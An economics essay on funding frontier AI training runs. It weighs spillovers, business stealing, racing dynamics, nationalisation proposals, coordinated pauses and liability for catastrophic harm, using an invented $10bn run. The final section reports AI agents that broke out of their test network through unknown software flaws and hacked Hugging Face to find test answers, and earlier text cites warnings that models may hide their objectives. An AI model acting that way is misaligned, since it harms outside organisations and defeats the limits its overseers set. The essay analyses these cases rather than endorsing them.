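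The main difficulty for the funding rule is that survey respondents were valuing access to any AI at all. Someone who would need to be paid $500 to go without AI might pay almost nothing to replace last spring's model with this autumn's. People who used several tools did not value access noticeably more than people who used one, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar answers. From March to July 2026 the value per user fell slightly, although developers were releasing better models, and the total grew only because more people used AI. A few months of survey data can't show that new models add little, but the $183bn does not measure the value of the next run.

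### What GATE can and cannot show

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of the world economy. In the model, investment in chips and research makes AI able to do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

The standard version therefore has no investors and calculates the best level of investment for society, given its assumptions. An optional setting makes the planner underestimate what research is worth to society. He then invests too little, and doesn't correct this mistake even when returns are higher than he expected. This is a reasonable way to represent investors who ignore spillovers, but the user chooses the size of the planner's mistake, and Epoch lists it among the inputs that remain highly uncertain. Because the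 user builds in the underinvestment, *GATE* can't show that investors spend too little today, though it can show how much a given spillover would matter for growth and automation.

### The second entry in the ledger

For the hypothetical run, let S be $8bn, divided as follows. Like the run's other numbers, these are invented.

| Who benefits | Value in today's money |
|---|---|
| Users of the model who would have paid more | $4.0bn |
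| Customers of rivals who imitate it | $2.5bn |
| Researchers and companies that use its published methods | $1.0bn |
| People whom it makes safer through better software security and defence | $0.5bn |
| Total (S) | $8.0bn |

The $4bn assumes that users would have paid an average of 22 cents more for every dollar they spent. They spend an extra $21.6bn on the model over its year at the frontier, so their surplus is about $4.8bn, or $4bn after the same discount for delay that investors apply. An S of $8bn is cautious by the standards of Bloom and his co-authors. If the social return were twice the private one, S would be at least $12bn.

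With V at $12bn, the surplus is now 12 + 8 − 10 = $10bn, before subtracting profit taken from rivals (B) and expected harm (pH). Investors would have funded the run anyway, so the spillovers make no difference to the decision. With V at $9bn, the surplus is still 9 + 8 − 10 = $7bn, but investors expect to lose $1bn and refuse to fund the run. Society then loses a worthwhile run unless B + pH exceeds $7bn.

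It matters why V is only $9bn. If rivals catch up after nine months instead of twelve, most of the missing $3bn goes to customers through lower prices, so S rises towards $11bn and the run is worth about as much to society as before. If the model turns out less useful, S will probably fall along with V. Investors decline in both cases, so the two look alike from the outside.

### Subsidies and purchases

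The simplest remedy is for the state to pay part of the cost. If it covers a tenth, the developer pays $9bn, the second run breaks even and society gets up to $7bn of net benefit for $1bn of public money.

But the first run also qualifies for the subsidy, because officials can't observe V and a developer that expects $12bn has an incentive to claim it expects $9bn. Subsidising a run that would have happened anyway transfers money from taxpayers to the developer's shareholders, and the taxes that fund it discourage work and investment. If that damage is 30 cents per dollar of tax, each $1bn subsidy wastes $0.3bn. If B + pH is zero, the scheme is worthwhile as long as it brings about at least one extra run for every 23 it subsidises. If B + pH is $6bn, an extra run adds only $1bn, so the scheme needs to bring about roughly one for every three it subsidises.

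A subsidy for all training also supports runs that society would be better off without. If B + pH for the second run were $9bn, the same $1bn of public money would cause a net loss of $2bn.

The state can be more selective by buying the benefit itself. For example, it could pay a developer $1bn to search the software of hospitals and power stations for flaws. If that work cost the developer little, V would rise from $9bn to nearly $10bn, and taxpayers would get something specific for their money. Purchases work for security and defence because the government can check what it received, but they don't help with the translator's $280.

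### Public computers and public models

Public computing supports research anyone can use, which is the spillover the market handles worst. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource has given academics access to chips and models since a pilot began in 2024. The task force that designed it proposed a budget of $2.6bn over six years, about a quarter of the cost of the hypothetical run. That budget could pay for many experiments on how models work and fail, but not for a frontier model.

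Some people want the state to build models as well. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacks the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a "public option", a government-developed model that would compete with private companies' models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, according to Schneier and Sanders. Two Swiss public universities released a model called Apertus in 2025 and published its training data and methods, so outsiders can build on it in ways that no frontier developer allows. But training it took less than a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Belfield proposes as a threshold.

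A public laboratory at the frontier would need staff who can do frontier work. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, ridicules the hope that governments could find "more affordable mission-driven staff". Such people already have jobs at OpenAI or Meta, and they are extremely expensive by the standards of ordinary taxpayers. A government could match their salaries, but then it would lose the saving the proposal promised.

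A successful public model could also displace private ones. If investors expect a cheap public model to match theirs after nine months instead of twelve, V falls to $9bn and they cancel a run they would have funded. Taxpayers would then pay for a replacement. A public model adds more when it does something companies have little reason to do, such as serving languages with few paying customers or letting researchers inspect everything about how it was made.

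### Owning the developers

The most prominent American proposal for state ownership would keep the existing AI companies and make the state a shareholder. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, points out that this would make Anthropic and OpenAI partly state-owned companies, which are common in other countries. The reasons it lists for the bill are compensation for the human writing on which the models were trained, votes that the state could use to steer the companies, and income for the public. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans favoured transferring half the stock to a public fund, according to Schena (2026).

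President Trump also talked in June about making the public a "partner" in the companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman had first suggested government stakes to Trump in early 2025. That suggestion is in some tension with Altman's later statement that governments should not pick winners or losers, although a state that holds shares in every large developer isn't choosing between them.

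Giving the public shares does not by itself make a developer go ahead with a run that investors refuse. A developer half owned by the public still gains from a run only if V exceeds C, and it still loses $1bn on the second run. The state would have to use its votes to push that run through, and private shareholders would bear half the loss, which would make investors warier of funding the company again.

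Investors might also fear that a one-time tax will be repeated. Suppose they see a chance q that the state takes half the shares again before the hypothetical run pays off. Their expected margin is then $12bn − q × $6bn, which falls below the $10bn cost once q is above one third. A tax meant to share the gains from AI could therefore prevent some of them. The size of q would depend on whether investors believed Congress's promise to impose the tax only once.

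Schneier and Sanders (not the senator) propose going further, but only if the companies fail. In their August 2026 essay, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never be profitable investments, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and have to compete with free ones. The products would still be useful to many people. If markets reject the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over without rewarding executives or investors. Public laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and utilities like those that supply water and electricity would run them for the public. The government would limit training according to its cost and public benefit, instead of letting companies duplicate each other's runs.

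This is the argument from spillovers applied to a whole company. If V is low because the value goes to users and imitators, a bankrupt developer may still be worth keeping. But a developer can also fail because its products aren't worth what they cost, and bankruptcy looks much the same in either case. Schneier and Sanders point to rapidly growing use, but when a product is free or sold below cost, growing use shows that people like it, not that it is worth the expense.

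The essay's point about free competitors also weakens its case for a rescue. If open-weight developers are only months behind and would keep going on their own, the public would lose just a few months of progress if OpenAI closed. The loss would be large only if those developers rely on the leading labs, for instance by training on the answers of the labs' models. The case for a rescue therefore depends on how much open-weight developers could do without frontier models to copy, which the essay doesn't examine.

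Markets have not rejected Anthropic, as its listing in November 2026 showed. If they did, a government that took it over would have to decide which of its computing contracts to honour. The payments Anthropic expects to make later in the decade average about $116bn a year, more than half of the $200bn research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress already manages. Schneier and Sanders also want to cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let those who object leave. If many did, the state would be left with chips and a model that was going out of date.

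Opponents of nationalisation worry less about its cost than about its effect on competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading developers a few years ago. It expects that under state control, review procedures would shut out such newcomers and political favours would replace competition. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) adds that companies would respond to the government's demands instead of their customers'. Even if the state chose its training runs perfectly, a "central government AI" could let officials watch citizens and decide what they read, which Ma reports is the main fear of Sacks, Trump's former AI chief.

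### The Atomic Energy Commission as an owner

Schneier and Sanders cite America's public laboratories as a precedent and count nuclear power among their successes. An opinion article that OODA Loop summarises uses the same history as a warning. It criticises the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb programme after 1946, for putting weapons ahead of electricity, which it argues might otherwise have become almost free.

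The complaint about priorities is fair. By law the commission owned the country's nuclear fuel and the plants that made it. Companies could build their own reactors after 1954 but could not own the fuel until 1964. In the commission's first two decades, the American stockpile grew from about a dozen warheads to more than 30,000. The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not open until 1957, and its reactor was developed from the Navy's programme.

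The claim about almost free electricity is much weaker. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, and an earlier start would not have eliminated the cost of concrete and steel. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, encouraged the same hope in 1954 when he predicted electricity "too cheap to meter".

The commission did pay for work that no private investor would have funded. In 1951 its experimental reactor in Idaho became the first to generate usable electricity, years before anyone could have made money from it. The commission also spent years on failures. With the Air Force, it put about $1bn into a nuclear-powered aircraft that had not flown when President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. A private company would probably have run out of money or patience sooner.

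The commission is a limited model for AI because in 1946 the government was the only customer for nuclear technology and employed most of the people who understood it. Frontier AI already has hundreds of millions of users, and nearly all the expertise is in companies. The commission's history is more useful as evidence of what a state owner is likely to want. Such an owner would probably give the most weight to defence, the one benefit in S that governments can already buy.

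### Would officials choose better runs?

A state funder's one real advantage over investors is that it is allowed to consider S. But it has to estimate S, and the best surveys so far leave it unclear whether to start from a typical user's $11 a month or an average of $124.50. Developers that want public money will supply generous estimates of their own. Officials may never discover that they overestimated S, because nobody collects it and it appears in no accounts, whereas investors who overestimate V find out within a year or two, when revenue falls short.

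Officials can limit the damage by paying only a small part of the cost. Suppose the state contributes $1bn to a $10bn run and private investors must put up the other $9bn without any guarantee. If they agree, they must expect V to be at least $9bn. If they are right, and leaving B and harm aside, society loses no more than about $1bn if S is zero and gains at least $7bn if S is $8bn. With those payoffs, officials could be wrong about S most of the time and still do some good.

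Suppose the state pays the whole $10bn for a run that would earn only $2bn. If the benefits investors cannot collect are worth $8bn, society only breaks even. If they are worth nothing, society loses $8bn on a plan no investor has checked. Basic research has to be funded this way, because it would earn almost nothing and private investors have little to check. But those projects usually cost millions, so a government can afford to back many and expect most to fail.

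Private co-funding limits the loss only because investors have checked V. They have no reason to check B or pH, so a run that passes this test and receives $1bn of public money could still take most of its revenue from rivals or cause far more than $1bn of harm.

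## Spending driven by rivalry between developers

Investors count profit taken from rivals (B in the ledger) like any other profit, because they have no reason to ask where a run's revenue comes from. Economists call this transfer business stealing, though it is legal. In an extreme case, a developer could spend $10bn on a model barely better than its rival's and win $12bn of the rival's profit. Its investors would gain $2bn, but society would get almost nothing for the $10bn spent.

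Frontier developers' customers switch to competitors. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, the share of text handled by open-weight models rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so usage can move to competitors much faster than revenue.

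### Why too many developers enter

In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston worked out when business stealing draws too many firms into a market. They assumed that each firm pays a fixed cost to enter, that all firms sell the same product, and that the price is above the cost of serving one more customer. A newcomer pushes the price down a little, so customers buy more in total, but some of the newcomer's sales are taken from older firms. The newcomer earns a profit on everything it sells, while society benefits only from the extra sales. Firms therefore keep entering even when a newcomer benefits society by less than its fixed cost.

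Suppose each developer must spend $10bn on a run before it can sell anything. The figures below come from a textbook model in which the demand curve is a straight line and each developer decides how much to sell given what the others sell.

| | Three developers | Seven developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to customers and developers before training costs | $300bn | $315bn |
| Training costs | $30bn | $70bn |
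| Net gain to society | $270bn | $245bn |
| Operating margin of each developer | $40bn | $10bn |

Three developers would be best for society. But with only three, each earns $40bn on a $10bn training run, so others join until there are seven and each run just breaks even. The four additional runs cost $40bn in total and add $15bn in benefits to society.

Mankiw and Whinston found that the problem can disappear when products differ. A new firm then adds variety, but customers keep part of the benefit, so too few firms may enter. Frontier models differ somewhat. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that customers may be happy to pay for both.

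Economists found a similar problem in patent races, where several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it gets paid. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) sets out an early model. Suppose an invention is worth $10bn, and a team that spends $3bn has an even chance of finding it. A team working alone gains $2bn on average. If a second team joins, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth $2.5bn, less than the $3bn the second team spends. But the second team has a 37.5% chance of winning the prize, because it can expect to be first in half the cases where both succeed. That chance is worth $3.75bn to the second team, so it joins, and $1.25bn of that amount comes out of the first team's expected winnings.

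### A contest between five developers

The simplest model of how much a race costs is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980. Let n identical developers compete for a prize W, and let each one's chance of winning equal its share of total spending, X. A developer that spends x expects to gain

W × x/X − x.

If it spends one more dollar, its chance of winning rises by (1/X) × (1 − x/X). The second factor is there because the extra dollar also increases the total, so the money it was already spending buys a slightly smaller share. The developer stops when an extra dollar wins exactly one more dollar on average. Since the developers are identical, x/X is 1/n, and

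(W/X) × (1 − 1/n) = 1, so X = W(n − 1)/n.

Five developers therefore spend four-fifths of the prize between them. If the prize is $50bn, each spends $8bn on a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $10bn. Each passes the investors' test, with an expected profit of $2bn. If society doesn't care who wins or how soon, a single $8bn run would be enough, and the other $32bn is wasted.

If all the developers halved their spending, their odds of winning wouldn't change. But an extra dollar would then win $2 on average, so each would want to raise its spending again.

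The result is sensitive to the assumptions. W is the difference between what the winner and a loser earn, and AI developers that come second still have customers. If the winner earns $30bn and the other four earn $5bn each, W is $25bn and total spending falls to $20bn. Developers also spend less when they are unequal. Two identical developers together spend half the prize, but if one needs $2 to achieve what the other achieves with $1, together they spend four-ninths of it. Developers spend more if the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and their combined spending can then equal the whole prize on average.

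Most importantly, the contest model leaves out the value of progress to society. If the race brings the AI model forward by eight months and each month is worth $4bn to society, the $32bn benefit equals the extra spending. The developers may also try different designs, and the best of five attempts is likely to be better than a single one.

### The third entry in the ledger

In the hypothetical run, the model brings in an extra $21.6bn of revenue during its year at the frontier. Suppose half of that comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, and that rivals also keep two-thirds of each dollar. The rivals then lose $7.2bn, so B is $6bn after the discount for delay. The half is a guess, and it may be too high for a market growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, even though, according to Mowshowitz, it was struggling relative to OpenAI and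 others at the time.

B leaves out price cuts that rivals make to keep their remaining customers. If a rival charges a customer $1 less, the rival loses $1 and the customer gains $1, so the cut doesn't change the social sum.

The surplus is now

12 + 8 − 6 − 10 = $4bn

before expected harm. The run is still worthwhile. With S at $8bn, business stealing alone would make it a net loss only if more than $10bn of its $12bn came from rivals. Bloom and his co-authors also found that spillovers outweighed business stealing across the American companies they studied. The run that investors refuse because they expect it to earn $9bn is now a much closer call. If it would also take $6bn from rivals, its surplus is only $1bn.

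A tax on business stealing by itself would do harm here. If the developer had to pay $6bn for the profit it takes from rivals, it would keep only $6bn from a run that costs $10bn, so it would cancel the run and society would lose $4bn. Investors ignore both S and B, and these mistakes partly offset each other, so an official who wants to prevent duplicated runs has to estimate both.

### How a race reduces spending on safety

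In the hypothetical run, each month of lead is worth $1bn. If the developer spends two extra months testing its finished model while rivals keep working, it loses $2bn and the run only breaks even. If every developer waits two months, this developer keeps its 12-month lead but is paid later, which costs it about $0.4bn at a 20% discount rate. A developer can therefore sincerely support a delay for everyone while refusing to delay alone.

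*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivalry between developers affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Teams may dislike losing to each other. Their enmity, e, is 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster, and 0 if they don't mind who succeeds.

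Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ. Doing so is worth about s − Δ to that team, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The leader is safe from being overtaken only if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so it chooses

s = Δ/e

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses safety of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, it can afford safety of 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%.

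In this model, having more teams generally increases the danger, and so does giving them more information about capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know the teams' relative capabilities has less reason to do so. This is an argument for having inspectors report their findings to a regulator but not to competitors.

The model leaves out the possibility that customers will pay for safety. Anthropic tells investors that the market will reward safe systems, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article that draws on Reuters. But Anthropic also says that its safety work takes a lot of resources and that the return is uncertain. Customers can hardly observe whether a developer has reduced a small risk of a very large failure, so the market probably rewards developers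 more for avoiding visible failures.

### What developers say about falling behind

Many people at the leading developers describe this pressure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz reprints most of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

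Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

Amodei made a similar argument in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman and Musk echoed his call for a coordinated slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals do the same. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic won't take the other steps unless the whole industry does.

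Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Dagens PS, citing Reuters, describes as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said Amodei had wanted to slow down future models that could fully automate AI research, for which today's safety measures would be inadequate. This explanation is consistent with the employees' statement, which was also about automated AI development. But a developer that felt it had to keep up would have done the same, so we can't infer from the release how much Anthropic would give up to slow the race.

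Anthropic has warned investors that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer precautions, TechCentral.ie reports. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety. Anthropic argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* A developer that believes this, and trusts itself more than its rivals, has a safety reason to stay ahead of them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such distrust of rivals counts as enmity and makes the race more dangerous.

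W would be much larger if AI began to design its successors, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Rivals currently catch up within months, but a developer whose models did its research might pull further ahead. Total spending in the contest would grow in proportion to W. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to reach this point, and the company claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement is not inevitable. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the company wants developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case self-improvement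 happens.

Developers that are raising money also have a reason to describe their market as a race with an enormous prize. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the recent warnings might be "PR and marketing", according to Dagens PS. Developers also sometimes slow down on their own. In September OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, which it would not have done if racing were always the better choice. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore too simple a description of their rivalry.

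### Lower prices and the fear of monopoly

Rivalry also has large benefits for customers. According to TechCentral.ie, the investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. In July OpenAI cut the price of a flagship model by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Better chips and methods explain part of this decline, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings.

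The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman worry that this competition won't last. They argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training is expensive but answering each additional question costs little, so a developer's costs per customer fall as it grows. A developer with a popular model also collects more data from users, which helps it improve the model and attract more users.

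Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, expect the market to stay competitive. They point out that matching last year's best model costs far less than building this year's. OpenAI spent more than $100m training GPT-4, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for about $5m. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that settles for a slightly worse model can save a lot of money. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matters less than it did, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems in environments that engineers build.

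They are less convincing when they argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare a speculative $1bn for training GPT-5 with the more than $13bn of revenue OpenAI expected in 2025. But that $1bn leaves out most of the research behind a model. In the first half of 2026, computing for training, research and internal use cost Anthropic more than a third of its revenue. Their prediction about followers looks more accurate. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are about four months behind on average.

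If followers keep catching up this quickly, they reduce the waste from racing as well as the danger of monopoly. A lead that lasts four months is worth less than one that lasts for years, so developers will spend less to win it. If Narechania and Sitaraman are right, developers are competing for lasting control of the market, which would justify spending much more.

Goldstein and Salib accept that duplicated investment is wasteful but think that innovation more than makes up for the waste. Because experts disagree about how to improve AI, Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. They conclude that the best response to market power might be to do nothing for now. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the view that innovation is greatest when firms have some market power, but not too much. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model doesn't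 settle whether innovation outweighs the waste, because it includes business stealing, which can make research excessive.

A licensing authority could reduce duplication by licensing fewer developers. In the contest, going from five developers to two cuts total spending from four-fifths of the prize to half. But the prize would probably grow, because the winner would face less competition. If it grew by more than 60%, the two developers together would spend more than the five had, and customers would have only two sellers.

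### When a joint slowdown becomes a cartel

Each of the five developers in the contest would gain $4bn if they all agreed to halve their spending. They would want this agreement even if AI were harmless, so their support for slowing down together is weak evidence that they are worried about safety.

Courts and regulators have rejected similar agreements. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A regulator could view a pact on how fast AI models improve as much the same kind of agreement. The developers would have a better defence than the carmakers, because making a model more capable can also make it more dangerous.

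Some legislators want the developers to cooperate anyway. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged developers to "work together" and wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter wouldn't protect developers from a federal antitrust case. Congress could grant an exemption, but officials would then need a way to check that developers used it only for safety.

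A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer should stop certain work when tests reveal a dangerous capability in its model, and that other developers should then pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. A test result would trigger the pause, whereas a cartel can restrict competition whenever it is profitable. An independent organization should run the tests, because developers that all wanted to slow down could easily agree that a model had failed.

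The developers' pricing and use of chips would also help show whether they had paused training for safety. A safety pause would leave them free to cut prices and to use chips meant for training to serve more customers. If they left those chips idle or also agreed on prices with each other, safety would be a poor explanation for the pause.

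## Harm to people who are not party to the investment

The hypothetical run is worth $4bn to society, not counting the harm it might do. That figure leaves out the probability of a catastrophe, p, and its size, H. Someone might use the model to engineer a pandemic, for instance, or the model might escape its developer's control and attack power grids.

Suppose H is $10tn. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of preventing one death in the United States at about $10m. At that value, $10tn is equivalent to a million deaths, which would be a terrible disaster but far short of human extinction. If p is 0.2%, or one in 500, the expected harm is 0.2% of $10tn, or $20bn.

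A court can't make a developer pay more than it has. Suppose this developer has $200bn in assets, a little less than the cash Anthropic held after its listing, and no catastrophe insurance. Its expected liability is then 0.2% of $200bn, or $0.4bn.

| $bn | Society | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin (V) | 12 | 12 |
| Benefits to others (S) | 8 | not counted |
| Profit taken from rivals (B) | −6 | not counted |
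| Expected harm (pH), or expected liability | −20 | −0.4 |
| Cost (C) | −10 | −10 |
| Total | −16 | 1.6 |

Investors fund the run even though the expected loss to society is $16bn. They would make the same decision even if they knew p and H exactly, because they bear only 2% of the expected harm, or $0.4bn. That figure is probably too high, since it assumes that victims can prove which model was responsible and that the courts still work.

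### Limited liability and the missing bargain

Limited liability also protects shareholders' houses and savings from claims by people the developer harms, so shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. An opinion article in Common Dreams describes this as a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with any harm to others. It argues that the assumption fails for a catastrophe, because nobody can pay for one afterwards.

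However, limited liability doesn't protect investors from the catastrophe itself. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer. If half of the $10tn damage falls on listed companies, the fund would lose $50bn in a catastrophe, so the run costs it an expected $100m. Its share of the run's expected profit is only $16m. The fund should therefore oppose the run out of self-interest. But it would have to work this out for itself and then win enough votes, and in Anthropic's case most of the votes belong to the founders.

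The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can sometimes deal with an externality by bargaining, but this is unlikely to work here. The potential victims expect to lose $20bn and the investors expect to gain $1.6bn, so both would be better off if the victims paid the developer $5bn to cancel the run. However, the potential victims are almost everyone, and the expected harm divided among eight billion people is $2.50 each, which is too little for anyone to organise a negotiation. Each person would also prefer to let the others pay. If they did raise the money, other companies would have an incentive to announce dangerous runs in the hope of being paid to cancel them.

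### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders him to pay. In the standard economic analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases.

Shavell's model has a potential injurer who can reduce the probability of an accident by taking care. Let x be the cost of that care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Society would like him to choose the x that minimises

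x + p(x) × H

which means spending on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, he has to pay for any harm he causes, however careful he was. But he can't pay more than his assets, A, so if he cares only about his average gain or loss he minimises

x + p(x) × A

instead. When A is smaller than H, each dollar of care saves him less than it saves society, and he stops too early. If A is small enough, he takes no care at all.

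For the hypothetical run, suppose that spending x billion dollars on safety divides the probability of catastrophe by 1 + x. Spending $1bn would then halve the probability, and spending $3bn would cut it to a quarter.

| Developer's assets | Spending on safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $200bn | nothing | 0.200% |
| $1.5tn | $0.7bn | 0.115% |
| $5tn | $2.2bn | 0.063% |
| $10tn | $3.5bn | 0.045% |

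The last row shows what society would want, because the developer in that row can pay for all the damage. The developer with $200bn spends nothing on safety, since the first $1bn would reduce its expected liability by only $0.2bn. In this example, it would need more than $500bn before any safety spending paid off.

Shavell distinguishes taking too little care from engaging in a dangerous activity at all. In his example, because an electricity company has only $100m to lose, it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may then also spend too little on running the plant safely. The hypothetical run has both problems. Even with $3.5bn well spent on safety, the expected harm is about $4.5bn, so the run's social value is $4bn − $3.5bn − $4.5bn = −$4bn. The best decision is not to train the model, and a rule that only made the developer more careful would not stop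 the run.

Courts often apply a negligence rule instead, under which an injurer pays only if he took less than the proper amount of care. This gives him a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees him from liability. In the example, a developer with assets of $2.5tn would spend the full $3.5bn on safety under a negligence rule, while under strict liability it would do so only with assets of $10tn. A developer with $200bn wouldn't spend the full amount under either rule, because its expected liability is only $0.4bn. The negligence rule also gives a careful developer less reason to ask whether the run should happen, because the developer pays nothing for the harm that its care doesn't prevent.

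Even a cautious developer may have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. For the hypothetical run, a fair premium for full cover would be $20bn, and 98% of it would protect other people. Shavell shows that an injurer who doesn't mind risk never buys such a policy voluntarily, and that one who dislikes risk buys it only if he has enough assets to protect. A developer's lack of insurance is therefore not evidence that it considers a catastrophe unlikely.

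### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophes

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also wrote that increasingly autonomous models could do harm at scale without human involvement, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions as they get better at concealing their objectives.

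Anthropic wrote that a catastrophe may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, it added that it might not get cover for some AI-related liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. The cover available has been tiny compared with H. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) gives $300m, or 0.003% of $10tn, as the top of a disputed range for OpenAI's cover against new AI risks. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits instead.

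Those lawsuits show where liability does work. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5bn over copyright, partly from its own funds. The authors could identify the company responsible, sue it and expect it to be able to pay. Semafor also notes that insurers had trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s but learned to price them. Insurers may learn to price many AI risks the same way, but they learn from frequent, moderate losses. A $10tn loss would bankrupt them before they could adjust their premiums.

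The warnings are weak evidence about p. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News, and shareholders who have been warned of a risk find it harder to sue over it later. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive has put the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%.

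Investors still wanted the shares despite the warnings. Shavell's theory would predict this, because most of the harm would fall on others. But investors would have behaved the same way if they thought the warnings were exaggerated, and we can't tell from the share price which explanation is right.

### Break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026

Outsiders have already suffered some harm from frontier models. Since July 2026, several leading developers have disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond the limits set for them. In the best-known case, OpenAI said its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their network while looking for the answers to a test.

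Such a break-in first harms the organisation that the agents attack. Its staff have to find the intruder, repair the flaws and check what was taken, all because of another company's test. Unless the developer compensates the organisation, this harm is an externality, though a small one compared with the others considered here. OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars and could almost certainly pay for the damage, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise.

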